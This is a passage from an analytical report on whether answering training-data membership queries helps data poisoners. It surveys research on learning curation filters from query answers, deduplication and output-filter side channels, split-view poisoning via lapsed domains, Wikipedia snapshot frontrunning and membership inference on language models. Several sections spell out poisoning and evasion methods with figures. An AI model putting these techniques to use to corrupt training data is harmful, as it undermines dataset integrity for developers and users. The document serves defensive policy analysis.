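Zhang and colleagues made this comparison with real pages. One of the tools they studied, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl's index listed 53 pages from the maze across four snapshots from 2025. Two of those snapshots held 36 of the pages, so the researchers searched the parts of the FineWeb dataset that came from those two. They found one page from the maze among more than 443 million documents. Its timestamp matched Common Crawl's to the second, so both copies came from the same visit.

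One survivor was about what they expected. Their copy of FineWeb's filters had kept 3.0% of archived maze pages, and the snapshot with the survivor held 34 such pages, so about one should survive (34 × 0.03 ≈ 1). They therefore learned little beyond what they already knew from the public filters. A closed developer's filters would not be public, so one survivor in 36 would be new information, but very imprecise, since it is compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 14%.

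Some open projects publish their data both before and after filtering. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that Hugging Face released the latest version of The Stack, a huge collection of public code, with a raw edition of 113.7 terabytes for teams that want to apply their own filters. Programmers can also check whether their code is included. A poisoner learns nothing more from a membership query here, because anyone can download and compare the raw and filtered editions.

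BigCode, the project behind earlier versions of The Stack, runs a similar lookup tool. Anyone can enter a username and see which of that user's code repositories are in the dataset, but requesting removal requires proof of ownership, as BigCode's *The Stack* explains. The tool carries a warning that BigCode ran an additional step for personal data before training its StarCoder models. A "yes" therefore means the code is in the dataset, but BigCode may have changed or removed part of it before training.

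A developer could hide what its filters remove by giving one combined answer for the raw crawl and the training set. Every crawled page would then get a "yes", whether or not the filters had removed it. But an author who wanted to know whether a model had trained on her book would learn only that the developer had held a copy at some point.

### Exact and approximate matching

With exact matching, each version of a text gets its own answer. A poisoner could, in principle, publish ten versions of a page that differed in one respect and ask which ones the pipeline had kept. But duplicate removal in a pipeline like Olmo 3's would keep only one of the ten near-copies, so the other nine would be missing for a reason unrelated to that difference. To avoid this, the poisoner would have to make the versions less alike, and they would then differ in several respects at once.

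Approximate matching, which AB 412 would have required, would hinder poisoners further because their different versions of a text would tend to get the same answer. It also works better for honest askers, who cannot know how extraction software altered their text. This is an exception to the usual tradeoff, in which more useful answers also reveal more to poisoners.

Exact matching helps both poisoners and honest authors because it works with canaries. A canary is a unique string, so it cannot have come from an unrelated page, and a "yes" shows that the text around it got into the data. A developer could make canaries harder to use by refusing to search for anything shorter than a paragraph, but honest authors who had put canaries in their work would then lose a reliable way to check for it.

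Text matching also depends on the asker knowing what the crawler captured. Zhang and colleagues looked at Poison Fountain, a service that generates new text for every request. Common Crawl had captured it 14 times and stored 14 different documents. Because there was no fixed text to search for, the researchers had to trace the documents through crawl records. In a maze built by a blogger, by contrast, the same pages appeared at many addresses, and 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents. One page appeared at 13 addresses. After duplicate removal, queries by address could return "yes" for at most one of the 13, even though the text was the same at all of them.

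### Learning a filter from its answers

Spammers have a similar problem to poisoners, and *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) works out how much a spammer can learn from a spam filter's answers. The attacker sends test messages to an account behind the filter and sees which ones arrive. The paper calls these tests "membership queries", but they reveal how the filter classifies a message, not whether the message is in a dataset.

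The attacker wants a message that the filter accepts and that differs as little as possible from the one they would like to send. Finding it does not require reconstructing the filter. Lowd and Meek assume the attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and count the tests needed from there.

They studied linear filters, which give a weight to each feature of a message (such as a particular word) and block the message if the weighted total exceeds a threshold *T*:

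w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T

If the attacker turns the blocked message into the accepted one by changing one feature at a time, the filter's output must flip at some point. The feature that flipped it must have a nonzero weight, and finding it takes at most *n* tests, where *n* is the number of features. When features can take any numerical value, further tests can measure the other weights relative to this one. The number of tests grows polynomially with *n*, which is slow enough to be practical in many cases.

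The problem is harder when features are either present or absent. Even finding out whether a particular feature ever matters is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. But Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can get a message accepted with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

They tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of tests ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and which words the attacker could change. More than half of the resulting messages had at most 17% more changes than the minimum. In 16.3% of the runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, the attacker never found a first feature that mattered.

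*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the theory to a wider family of filters, those whose accepted items or rejected items form a convex set. In a convex set, everything on a straight line between two members is also a member. A rule that pages must be neither too short nor too long accepts a convex set, and so does a series of such rules. Olmo 3's quality filter might not, because its thresholds vary by topic. An earlier version, *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), emphasises that the attacker can succeed without fully estimating the boundary between accepted and rejected items, which is hard in general.

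The theory applies to poisoners insofar as they also need only an acceptable version of a text, not full knowledge of the filter. The main difference is speed. A spammer can see within moments whether a message arrived and choose the next test accordingly. A poisoner would have to publish a page, wait for a crawler to collect it and for the developer to build a dataset, and then wait for a reply, which could take up to the 30 days AB 412 would have allowed. The developer could change the filter before the poisoner completed even a few rounds.

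The poisoner could save time by publishing all the test pages in one batch, but would need many more of them. Suppose a filter's minimum length has 1,024 possible values. If the poisoner sees each result before choosing the next test, ten tests are enough to find the value, because each one halves the range. A single batch would need 1,023 pages to guarantee finding the exact value, and crawlers would miss many of those pages.

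The theory also assumes that a filter always gives the same answer about the same item. A curation pipeline may not, because crawling is partly random and a page's chance of surviving duplicate removal depends on what other people have published. Lowd and Meek left noisy filters as an open question, along with whether knowledge of a filter would still be useful after its owner had retrained it. The 2010 work assumes that the filter stays the same during the attack.

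A poisoner could avoid the wait by asking about pages that other people have already published. Each answer would label a page as present or absent, and the poisoner could train an imitation of the filter on the labelled pages. This method would lack the guarantees that come from designing each test, and it would require a query interface that answers questions about other people's pages.

Graf and colleagues tested the value of feedback under much better conditions than a query interface would provide. They had a language model write comments with a given message, ran each comment through extraction and filtering, and gave the results back to the model so it could improve its next attempt. Survival did not significantly increase over successive rounds, probably because the filters evaluate the whole page and a short comment changes little about it. Feedback might be more useful to someone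 who controls an entire page, since they can change more of it.

### Leaks from duplicate removal and output filters

When a pipeline removes duplicates, whether it keeps one document can depend on the others, so an answer about one can reveal something about another. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) studied this sort of leak, which comes from the systems around a model and not from the model alone, in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. If a pipeline deletes every copy of a repeated document, the absence of one copy is evidence that there was another. The evidence is weaker if the pipeline keeps one copy, because that copy might be the asker's.

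They tested the idea on small image classifiers, using each model's behaviour to judge whether duplicate removal had deleted certain images. Without duplicate removal, the best existing attack identified 30.5% of the target images in the training data while wrongly flagging one absent image in a thousand. When the pipeline deleted all copies, their attack identified 99.6%. It identified 45.6% when the pipeline kept one image from each set of exact copies, and 96.0% when it kept one from each set of approximate copies. A developer that answered membership queries would make the attack easier still, because the attacker would no longer have to guess from the model's behaviour whether an image had been deleted.

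It is more useful for a poisoner to learn how similar two documents can be before a pipeline treats them as duplicates. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a developer may reuse the same deduplication procedure for several datasets, so an attacker could learn this threshold from an old dataset and rely on it later, even if the developer has changed other filters. The researchers still recommend removing duplicates because models are much more likely to memorise repeated text.

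Some developers, including GitHub with its coding assistant Copilot, also filter a model's output to stop it from repeating training data. If the model can produce a passage with an ideal filter switched on, the passage is not in the training data, but if it fails to produce a passage that it would otherwise write, the filter has probably found a match. Debenedetti and colleagues used Copilot's filter to estimate that GitHub had last collected the training code in October 2021, even though the filter seemed to match text only approximately and gave some false matches. A developer that refuses membership queries but runs such a filter therefore still provides an unintended way to make them.

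They also simulated a more serious leak. They added 1,000 secret keys to the list of passages that an output filter blocked, without training the model on them. By testing possible continuations one small piece at a time, they recovered about 90% of the keys, using 338,000 to 376,000 queries on average, depending on the model. The list was a Bloom filter, the kind of table that Data Portraits publishes. This leak threatens privacy more than it helps poisoners, but it is a good reason not to combine exact matching of short strings with unlimited queries.

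Answers about public pages can expose a developer's private files. Some developers select public data by comparing it with a private reference collection, and Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) showed in *Curation Leaks* that the selection can reveal the collection's contents. They scored a pool of 12.8 million public items, rating each by its closest match in the private set. From the list of selected and rejected items alone, they recovered all the private images that had influenced the scores. Many private images had no influence, including 98% of those in a medical dataset. A method that averages over the whole private set leaked much less, although small sets were still vulnerable.

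A poisoner who recovered a reference collection would have a good idea of what the filter favours. However, Wahdany and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the selection method, had a list of candidate private images, and could see the decision on every public item. An attacker using a query interface would have to make millions of queries to learn the same decisions. Many text-quality classifiers would probably also leak less than the image method did, because they learn general patterns from many examples, which is closer to averaging than to finding a closest match.

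### The cleaned version of LAION-5B

A maintainer who publishes two versions of a dataset effectively answers a membership query about every item in either version. This created a problem for LAION-5B, the list of image addresses behind Have I Been Trained. In December 2023, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of its links led to confirmed or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION, which maintains the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Anyone who still had the old version could compare the two to see which entries were gone. If LAION had removed only the illegal links, that comparison would have identified all of them.

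LAION (2024) found 2,236 matches with material already known to child-protection organisations and the Stanford researcher. The organisations and the researcher had supplied hashes (numerical fingerprints of images or addresses), so LAION could remove the matching entries without opening any links. LAION had already hashed its own images in 2023, after Carlini and colleagues published their work on poisoning, to prevent anyone from slipping false images into the dataset.

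Besides the 2,236 matches, LAION removed entries using broader filters for suspicious or sexual content, which took out about 65 million entries in one edition and 176 million in a stricter one. The matches make up only about one in 29,000 of the entries missing from the less strict edition. LAION therefore considers it safe to compare the old and new editions, and it encourages people with old copies to clean them this way. People must state an affiliation and agree to conditions to download the new editions.

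Removing so many entries makes it hard to pick out the few illegal links, provided that outsiders have no easy way to sort the rest. But it also exposes the filters, because it gives outsiders tens of millions of examples of what the broader filters reject. That did LAION little harm, since it had described those filters publicly. A closed developer that answered queries about successive versions of its training data could not protect both secrets this way, because each extra page it removed to conceal a few sensitive ones would give outsiders another example of how its filters work.

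## What answers reveal about when data is collected

Knowing when data is collected mainly helps an attacker who can change a page only briefly, such as a Wikipedia vandal whose edit volunteers will soon undo. An attacker who owns a website hardly needs the date, because they can leave poisoned text up for years and wait for a crawler. Carlini and colleagues studied both situations in 2022 and 2023, and their results are the main evidence that timing can help a poisoner.

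### Split-view poisoning and frontrunning

Split-view poisoning exploits the delay between listing a web address in a dataset and downloading what is there. LAION-400M and LAION-5B, for example, are lists of image addresses. If a domain's registration lapses before a user downloads the images, anyone can buy the domain and serve different images from the same addresses.

Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets of this kind, three of faces and seven of captioned images. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. The share of images on lapsed domains was 0.29% in LAION-2B-en, released in 2022, and 6.48% in PubFig, released in 2010. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). COYO-700M was exposed from the day of its release because collecting it took nearly a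 year and some domains lapsed in that time.

The researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the visitors, who received an error message instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The attacker wouldn't have needed to predict any of them, because a domain's new owner controls what every later visitor receives. The researchers also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used this attack, and found none.

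Frontrunning requires good timing. The attacker edits a page just before a scheduled snapshot, and the snapshot preserves the edit even if a moderator reverses it minutes later. Wikipedia is an obvious target because it forbids crawling its live site and offers regular snapshots instead. In 2022, copying the English edition took nearly a day, so knowing the start date was not enough. But the software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published its progress live. This let Carlini and colleagues predict the copying time of most articles to within about 30 minutes.

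The researchers then used 18 months of edit history to estimate how long a bad edit lasts. About 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. From this and the uncertainty in their predictions, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and smaller editions were often easier targets because their snapshots were shorter and more regular. These estimates come from past records, as the researchers made no edits. They expected account bans and edit rate limits to keep a real attacker well below these rates.

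Wikimedia has since changed how it makes snapshots. In January 2026, it decided to publish a new kind of export and end the mid-month snapshots, according to an entry in its public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The new exports come from a table of current page text that Wikimedia updates daily (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025). An attacker would therefore need to know when the last update before an export picks up a given article. Nobody appears to have measured how predictable that timing is, so the 6.5% estimate may be too high or too low for the new exports.

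The date of the export is still easy to predict. Engineers scheduled the new exports for fixed days to match the old calendar, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Wikimedia directs users to the new exports on its download page and calls the older text files deprecated, but in January its engineers had no plan to stop producing the older file of article text. In the Phabricator entries, the engineers discuss stability and computing costs but not making the timing harder to guess.

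### Dating a page from its versions

Carlini and colleagues did not need membership queries because the datasets and snapshot schedules were public. A closed developer usually does not publish the dates of its own crawl, but membership queries about a page that changes over time could reveal them.

Suppose the owner of the bicycle site posts a notice about the weekly ride and replaces it every Monday. A developer's crawler visits once during the year. The owner later asks whether each of the year's 52 notices is in the training data. If the answer is "yes" only for the notice that was up from 9 to 15 March, the crawler probably visited that week.

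If the owner changes the notice *n* times at equal intervals over a period *T*, the answers narrow the collection date to a range of length *T*/*n*. Monthly changes would narrow it to about 30 days and daily changes to one day. More versions also mean more questions, since the owner may have to ask about nearly every version.

She needs far fewer questions if she leaves the old notices on the page and adds each new one below them. A "yes" then means the crawler came after she posted that notice, and a "no" means it came before, so each answer can halve the remaining range. Six questions are enough for 52 weekly notices, and nine for 365 daily ones. Unlike someone testing a filter, she doesn't have to wait for a new crawl between questions. Under AB 412, she could have asked about all the notices in one request once she had registered them.

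Carlini and colleagues used the same reasoning to find out when Wikipedia's software copied each article. They compared the public snapshot with the public edit history and noted the last edit that the snapshot included and the first that it missed. These edits were often several days apart, but the software copied articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles could narrow the range. The estimates were off by no more than 27 minutes on average. Someone using a query interface could combine answers about different pages in this way only if they knew the order in which the crawler visited them.

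The bracket can be wrong or useless for several reasons, the most serious being that old text stays online elsewhere. A "yes" for the March notice shows only that the developer collected a copy in March or later. If a cycling club had reprinted the notice, the crawler could have found the reprint in September.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found many such copies in real training sets. The makers of the Falcon RefinedWeb dataset excluded Wikipedia's own domain, but Wikipedia text still got in from other sites. The training data for the RedPajama models included a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, yet more than 80% of its Wikipedia documents matched versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, whose snapshots have known dates but contain a lot of older text.

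Duplicate removal can hide earlier visits. If the crawler visited the bicycle page four times and the pipeline kept only the newest of several near-copies, as Olmo 3's does, the answers would reveal only the last visit. Approximate matching can also defeat the method. If only the short notice changed, a search for similar pages would return "yes" for all 52 versions. Approximate matching wouldn't hide the date if the page's whole text changed every week. If the filters had removed the page, every answer would be "no" and the owner would learn nothing about the date.

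How much the owner learns also depends on the type of answer:

| What the developer discloses | What it reveals about when the crawler visited |
|---|---|
| The period of crawling in an EU summary | The first and last months of the whole crawl, which for GPT-6 Astra are 13 years apart |
| "Yes" for the page's current text | The visit came after the last change to the page |
| "Yes" or "no" for each of 52 weekly versions | The week of the visit, if no other site copied the text |
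| The recorded date of the stored copy | The day or even the second of the visit |

A developer that wants to protect its crawl dates therefore has good reason to leave dates out of its answers, as AB 412 would have allowed. Most authors would lose little, because those asking whether a model trained on their work rarely need to know which day a crawler found it. A date could matter to a publisher that changed its licence or started blocking crawlers. The developer could tell that publisher whether it collected the work before or after the change, which would reveal much less than an exact date.

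### Logs, calendars and cutoffs

The owner of the bicycle site can date the crawler's visit more easily, since her server can record every request. Carlini and colleagues used such records to find people who were downloading a particular dataset, even when those people didn't identify themselves. Their domains received about 15 million requests a month. They looked for internet addresses that requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and made at least half of their requests there for those images. For one dataset, this cut the number of addresses from 2,401 a month to 64. They also found that most people worked through the list in order, some in a few hours and others over several weeks.

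If a crawler visited a site in March, June and September, the owner can't tell from the server log which copy the developer used for training, or whether it used any of them. Membership queries about the three versions could reveal this, so they do leak something beyond what the log shows. But the extra information is of little use to an attacker who owns the site and can keep the poisoned text up for all three visits.

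Common Crawl's calendar is also public, and anyone can look up when its crawler captured a page. A developer may not disclose which Common Crawl snapshots it used, but membership answers about successive versions of a page could help identify them. However, those snapshots are already complete, so nobody can plant anything in them.

Many developers publish a cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists a cutoff of June 2026 for Anthropic's current models and for the main training of Grok 4.7. Nemotron 3 Ultra's developer gives September 2025 for the main training data and May 2026 for the data used in later training. The review found no stated cutoffs for DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), Anthropic publishes separate dates for when a model's training data ends and when its reliable knowledge ends.

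Outsiders can estimate a cutoff when the developer does not publish one. Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity, or how badly it predicts a text, on these versions. The month with the lowest perplexity should best match the training data.

For models trained on the Pile, the low point was around March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia snapshot. For RedPajama, it was in mid-2019, nearly four years before its Wikipedia snapshot, because older copies outnumbered the new articles. The method still worked with 100 articles but became less consistent with 50. It needs the probabilities that a model assigns to words, so it works best on models that anyone can download.

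In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used only a model's answers to estimate when its training data was collected. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then chose 1,713 by hand, including one about the date of an actor's death. They then looked for the point at which a model's scores suddenly fell.

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Estimate from news questions |
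|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | August 2024 | May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Mid-2024 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 3 also had smaller drops in February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such early drops may come from separate stages of training. Asking a model directly for its cutoff was much less reliable. Grok-4 gave November 2023, which was a year too early.

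Methods that rely on a model's behaviour estimate when a dataset or a large source ends, usually to within a few months, but they can't date a crawler's visit to one small website. Membership queries could therefore give more precise dates, especially for pages whose server logs the asker cannot see.

### Predicting the next collection

An attacker who wants to frontrun the next collection has to predict when it will happen, and the date of a past collection helps only if the developer follows a pattern. Wikipedia's snapshots followed one, so Carlini and colleagues could use one snapshot to predict the timing of the next.

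The attacker also needs a precise prediction. Suppose a bad edit stays up for 2.5 hours, which Carlini and colleagues give as the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia, and that collection is equally likely at any moment in a known period. For a single edit, the chance of being online at the right moment is roughly 2.5 hours divided by the length of the period:

- 30 days: 2.5 ÷ 720 ≈ 0.3%
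- One week: 2.5 ÷ 168 ≈ 1.5%
- One day: 2.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 10%

If the attacker can predict the collection time to within 2.5 hours, the edit is almost certain to be included. This is a simplification, since many bad edits disappear within minutes and a few last for days. But it suggests that a one-week bracket, like the one from the bicycle notices, would be little use for frontrunning a well-moderated site, even if the developer repeated its schedule exactly. Such a bracket would be more useful on a site where moderators take several days to remove a bad post.

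A web crawl is also harder to predict than a Wikipedia snapshot. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so knowing when one page was visited reveals little about when another was. Olmo 3 draws on 104 Common Crawl snapshots, and the text of a page could have come from any of them. If the owner of the bicycle site found that a developer had collected her page in March for three models in a row, she might expect another visit the following March. But she would have had to wait for three models to see that pattern, while a server log could show her the crawler's latest visits immediately.

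Developers don't have to follow Wikipedia's public calendar either. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, offers bulk snapshots on a schedule the customer controls, as well as a live stream of every change. Outsiders can't tell from the public calendar when such a customer last updated its copy. Membership queries about successive versions of articles could narrow that date to an unusually short window, because Wikipedia's edit history records the exact time of every edit. If the customer updated its copy at the same time each month, the answers might help someone frontrun the next update.

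Query answers therefore reveal the most additional information about timing when an attacker can briefly edit someone else's page, cannot see that site's logs, and is targeting a developer that collects the page on a regular but private schedule. The query interface would also have to answer questions about pages the asker does not own and distinguish between versions of a page.

### Hashes, random order and delays

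Developers and dataset maintainers can make knowledge of collection times less useful to poisoners, whether or not they answer membership queries. Carlini and colleagues proposed different defences for their two attacks.

To defend against split-view poisoning, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes. A user who downloads the file later recomputes the hash and discards the file if the hashes don't match. A new owner of a lapsed domain could then remove an image from the dataset but not replace it.

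Harmless changes to an image also alter its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in the original CC3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their 2018 versions exactly. Many of the others had probably just changed size or format. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of these images, but an attacker can design an image to fool it.

By the final version of the work, six datasets had added hashes, including CC3M and LAION-400M, and the most popular download tool could check them. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional because many users would rather have more data. Three large datasets released after the researchers first published their findings had no hashes. Reviewers objected that the attack succeeds only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade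 lacked these checks.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes how engineers added hashes to the new Wikipedia exports. Users can check a hash to confirm that a file has not changed since Wikimedia made it, but the hash cannot detect poison that was already in the file. Similarly, a closed developer that crawls pages and stores its own copies does not need hashes to protect the text from later changes to the websites. However, storing the text does not prevent frontrunning.

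The first defence against frontrunning is to copy pages in a random order over a longer period. If Wikipedia spread its copying randomly over 24 hours and moderators removed malicious edits after 2.5 hours, about 90% of articles would be copied without an attacker's single edit to them (1 − 2.5/24). Past dates would then be much less useful for predicting the next one. The snapshot would take longer, and the protection is weaker if the attacker uses several accounts to restore an edit each time a moderator removes it. A developer with its own crawler could also vary the time of its visits, so that even exact answers about old visits would not reveal when to expect the next.

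The second defence is to copy a page and then wait before accepting the new text. Moderators can review recent edits during the wait, and the maintainer applies their corrections before releasing the snapshot. In Carlini and colleagues' data, extending the wait from five minutes to a day would have raised the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot. This works even if the attacker knows exactly when the page is copied. A one-day delay would matter little for most language models, since their data is often months old by the time the public can use them, but it would matter more for a service that depends on the latest news.

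A delay works only if somebody reviews the page. Attackers could choose rarely visited articles or languages with few moderators, or make changes so subtle that reviewers accept them. Most of the web has no independent reviewers, and attackers decide which edits stay on their own websites.

For collections like Common Crawl, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites, which would force an attacker to control more of them. The rule would also exclude a lot of honest writing. For example, the repair advice on the bicycle site would be excluded unless other sites had copied it.

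## What outsiders can already infer from the model itself

The second premise of the leak argument is that attackers cannot get the information in a developer's answers any other way. Crawl indexes and server logs show which pages a crawler fetched, but not whether a closed developer trained on them. Outsiders might be able to infer this from the model itself, because training on a text makes a model slightly better at predicting it. If they could reliably detect that improvement, they would learn little from a query interface that they couldn't find out on their own. In practice, they can sometimes detect it for a large collection of texts, but rarely for a single page.

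### Testing a single text

Membership inference usually starts with a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens:

loss = −(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p*(token | earlier tokens)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the simplest test is to guess that a text was in the training data if its loss is below a chosen threshold.

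A low loss doesn't prove that a model trained on a text, because some texts are easy to predict anyway. A standard cookie notice has a low loss in almost any model, even one that never trained on that particular copy. Carlini, Chien and colleagues tried the loss test on an image classifier, using equal numbers of training images and other images (*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, 2021). The test was right 60% of the time. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the safest guesses, only 48% came from the training data.

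They therefore recommend judging a test by its true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, meaning the share of training items it identifies when its threshold is strict enough to wrongly flag only, say, one absent item in a hundred. Tests with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in this rate. A test that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody, but only the certain identifications are useful to an attacker.

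Their own test, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, corrects for texts that are easy to predict. The tester trains many reference models, some with the item in their training data and some without it. The tester then records the loss that each model gives the item, fits a bell curve to each of the two groups, and compares the target model's loss with both:

Λ = *p*(observed loss | trained with the item) / *p*(observed loss | trained without it)

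A cookie notice would have a low loss in both groups, so its ratio would be close to 1 and the test would not flag it. At low false-positive rates, LiRA succeeded ten times as often as earlier tests. Its main drawback is the computation needed to train the reference models, which should resemble the target as closely as possible.

### Why these tests fail on language models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests that need less computation on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. These models were trained on the Pile, a text collection whose makers had set part of it aside for testing, so the researchers could compare texts in the training data with texts from the same sources that were left out.

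Each test's score is the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random text that was not in the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. No test scored above 0.6 on any source except computer code.

One reason is that a language model trains on an enormous amount of text and typically goes through it about once, so each text leaves only a small trace. In tests on other models that had gone through their data several times, the scores rose with each pass.

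Another reason is that absent texts often resemble training texts. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the absent Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in the absent code. When the researchers kept only absent Wikipedia articles with an overlap of 20% or less, the loss test's score rose from 0.516 to 0.666. The comparison became less fair because the remaining articles were unusual, but the increase shows how much harder ordinary overlap makes it to tell absent texts from training texts.

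The tests are also sensitive to tiny edits. When Duan and colleagues replaced one token of a training text with a random one, the tests nearly always classified the text as absent. That would be a problem for a poisoner, who doesn't know exactly how extraction and clean-up altered a page before training.

Some earlier studies reported much higher scores, but many of them compared old texts with new ones. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) beat the best reported result on each of eight published test sets using simple rules that did not involve a model.

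| Test set | False-positive rate | Caught by the best published test | Caught without using a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia articles) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg (books) | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

WikiMIA's training texts date from before 2017, and its non-training texts from after 2022. Checking the latest date mentioned in each text identified 52.3% of the training texts, and a classifier that counted words identified 94.7%. For the arXiv papers, the rule classified a paper as training data if it cited nothing from 2022 or later.

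An attacker who compared old pages with new ones in this way would mostly learn the model's cutoff date, which developers often publish and outsiders can estimate.

### The strongest attacks so far

The tests Duan and colleagues used might have failed because they were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues checked this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by running LiRA on a scale that few attackers have the resources for. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters, and used 128 of them in each attack.

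LiRA clearly beat guessing, but not by much. On target models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, its highest score was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. On the largest model, it scored only 0.553. It scored above 0.7 only under less typical conditions, such as a smaller dataset or repeated passes, and reached 0.797 on one model after ten passes.

Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected by chance. For many other texts, LiRA's classification could change if the researchers trained the same kind of model again with the data in a different random order.

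*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that earlier work overstated LiRA's effectiveness. LiRA's precision drops well below near-perfect levels when the target model is not overfitted and few candidates are in the training data. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank items by likelihood of membership instead of picking out a few supposedly certain members.

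Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent measurement in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last main stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer had published the training data and its exact order. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents with similar sources, lengths and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. The developer's own version of the model was an almost ideal reference because it had trained on the same data in the same order, except for the insertions.

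One document from each of 4,832 pairs of new documents was inserted once into the training data. Training had a clear average effect, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. But the effect was rarely enough to identify an individual document. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the main test detected 3.8% of the inserted documents, and a refined version detected 8.8%.

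No outsider would have such a good reference. Scores depended heavily on what the tester had to compare with:

| What the tester compares the model with | Score | Matched pairs needed to test a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.566 at best | Not reported |
| The published model from before the last stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model retrained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The ideal reference | 0.767 | 13 |

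Even the ideal reference would be of little use for searching the web for pages that a developer had kept. Suppose a tester picks captured pages at random, one in eighty of them is in the training data (as with Olmo 3's main mix), and the test catches 3.8% of the included ones at a false-positive rate of 1%. The chance that a flagged page is really in the data is then:

(0.0125 × 0.038) / (0.0125 × 0.038 + 0.9875 × 0.01) ≈ 4.6%

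About 95 of every 100 flagged pages would therefore be false alarms. A developer's answer would contain no false alarms if the developer searched the dataset accurately.

Some texts are easier to detect than this average suggests. With a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52.0% of posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. The posts are short and often formulaic, so their scores vary less. The 52.0% figure depends on the ideal reference and on having other posts from the same site that are known to be absent from the training data, so an attacker who posts on forums might not match it.

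Repetition helps much more. The test caught 6% of arXiv papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. Each figure for repeated papers comes from only about 100 pairs. Removing duplicates from the training data weakens this signal. But some developers, including Olmo 3's, deliberately repeat their best documents, so the documents that a quality classifier rates highest may also be the easiest for outsiders to detect.

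Later training weakens the trace of a document but doesn't necessarily remove it. Documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end, but they had started with a larger effect and ended up about as detectable as later ones. Turning the model into a chat assistant left 89% of the average effect. Banaei and colleagues could not afford to repeat the much longer main training before this stage, so their results may not hold for documents from that period.

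The tester also needs the right version of the text. In a smaller experiment, the model had been trained on the source code of scientific papers. When the researchers tested it with text taken from PDFs of the same papers, the effect was only about a third as large.

### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence about individual texts can add up to strong evidence about a collection. Dataset inference, introduced in *Dataset Inference* (2021) to settle disputes over stolen models, uses this fact. An image classifier tends to place its training images further from the boundaries between categories than new images, and a copy of the classifier should show the same difference. A company that suspects a rival of copying its classifier knows which images it trained on, so it can test the rival's model for this difference. With as few as 50 of its private training images, the company could show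 with over 99% confidence that the rival's model derived from its own.

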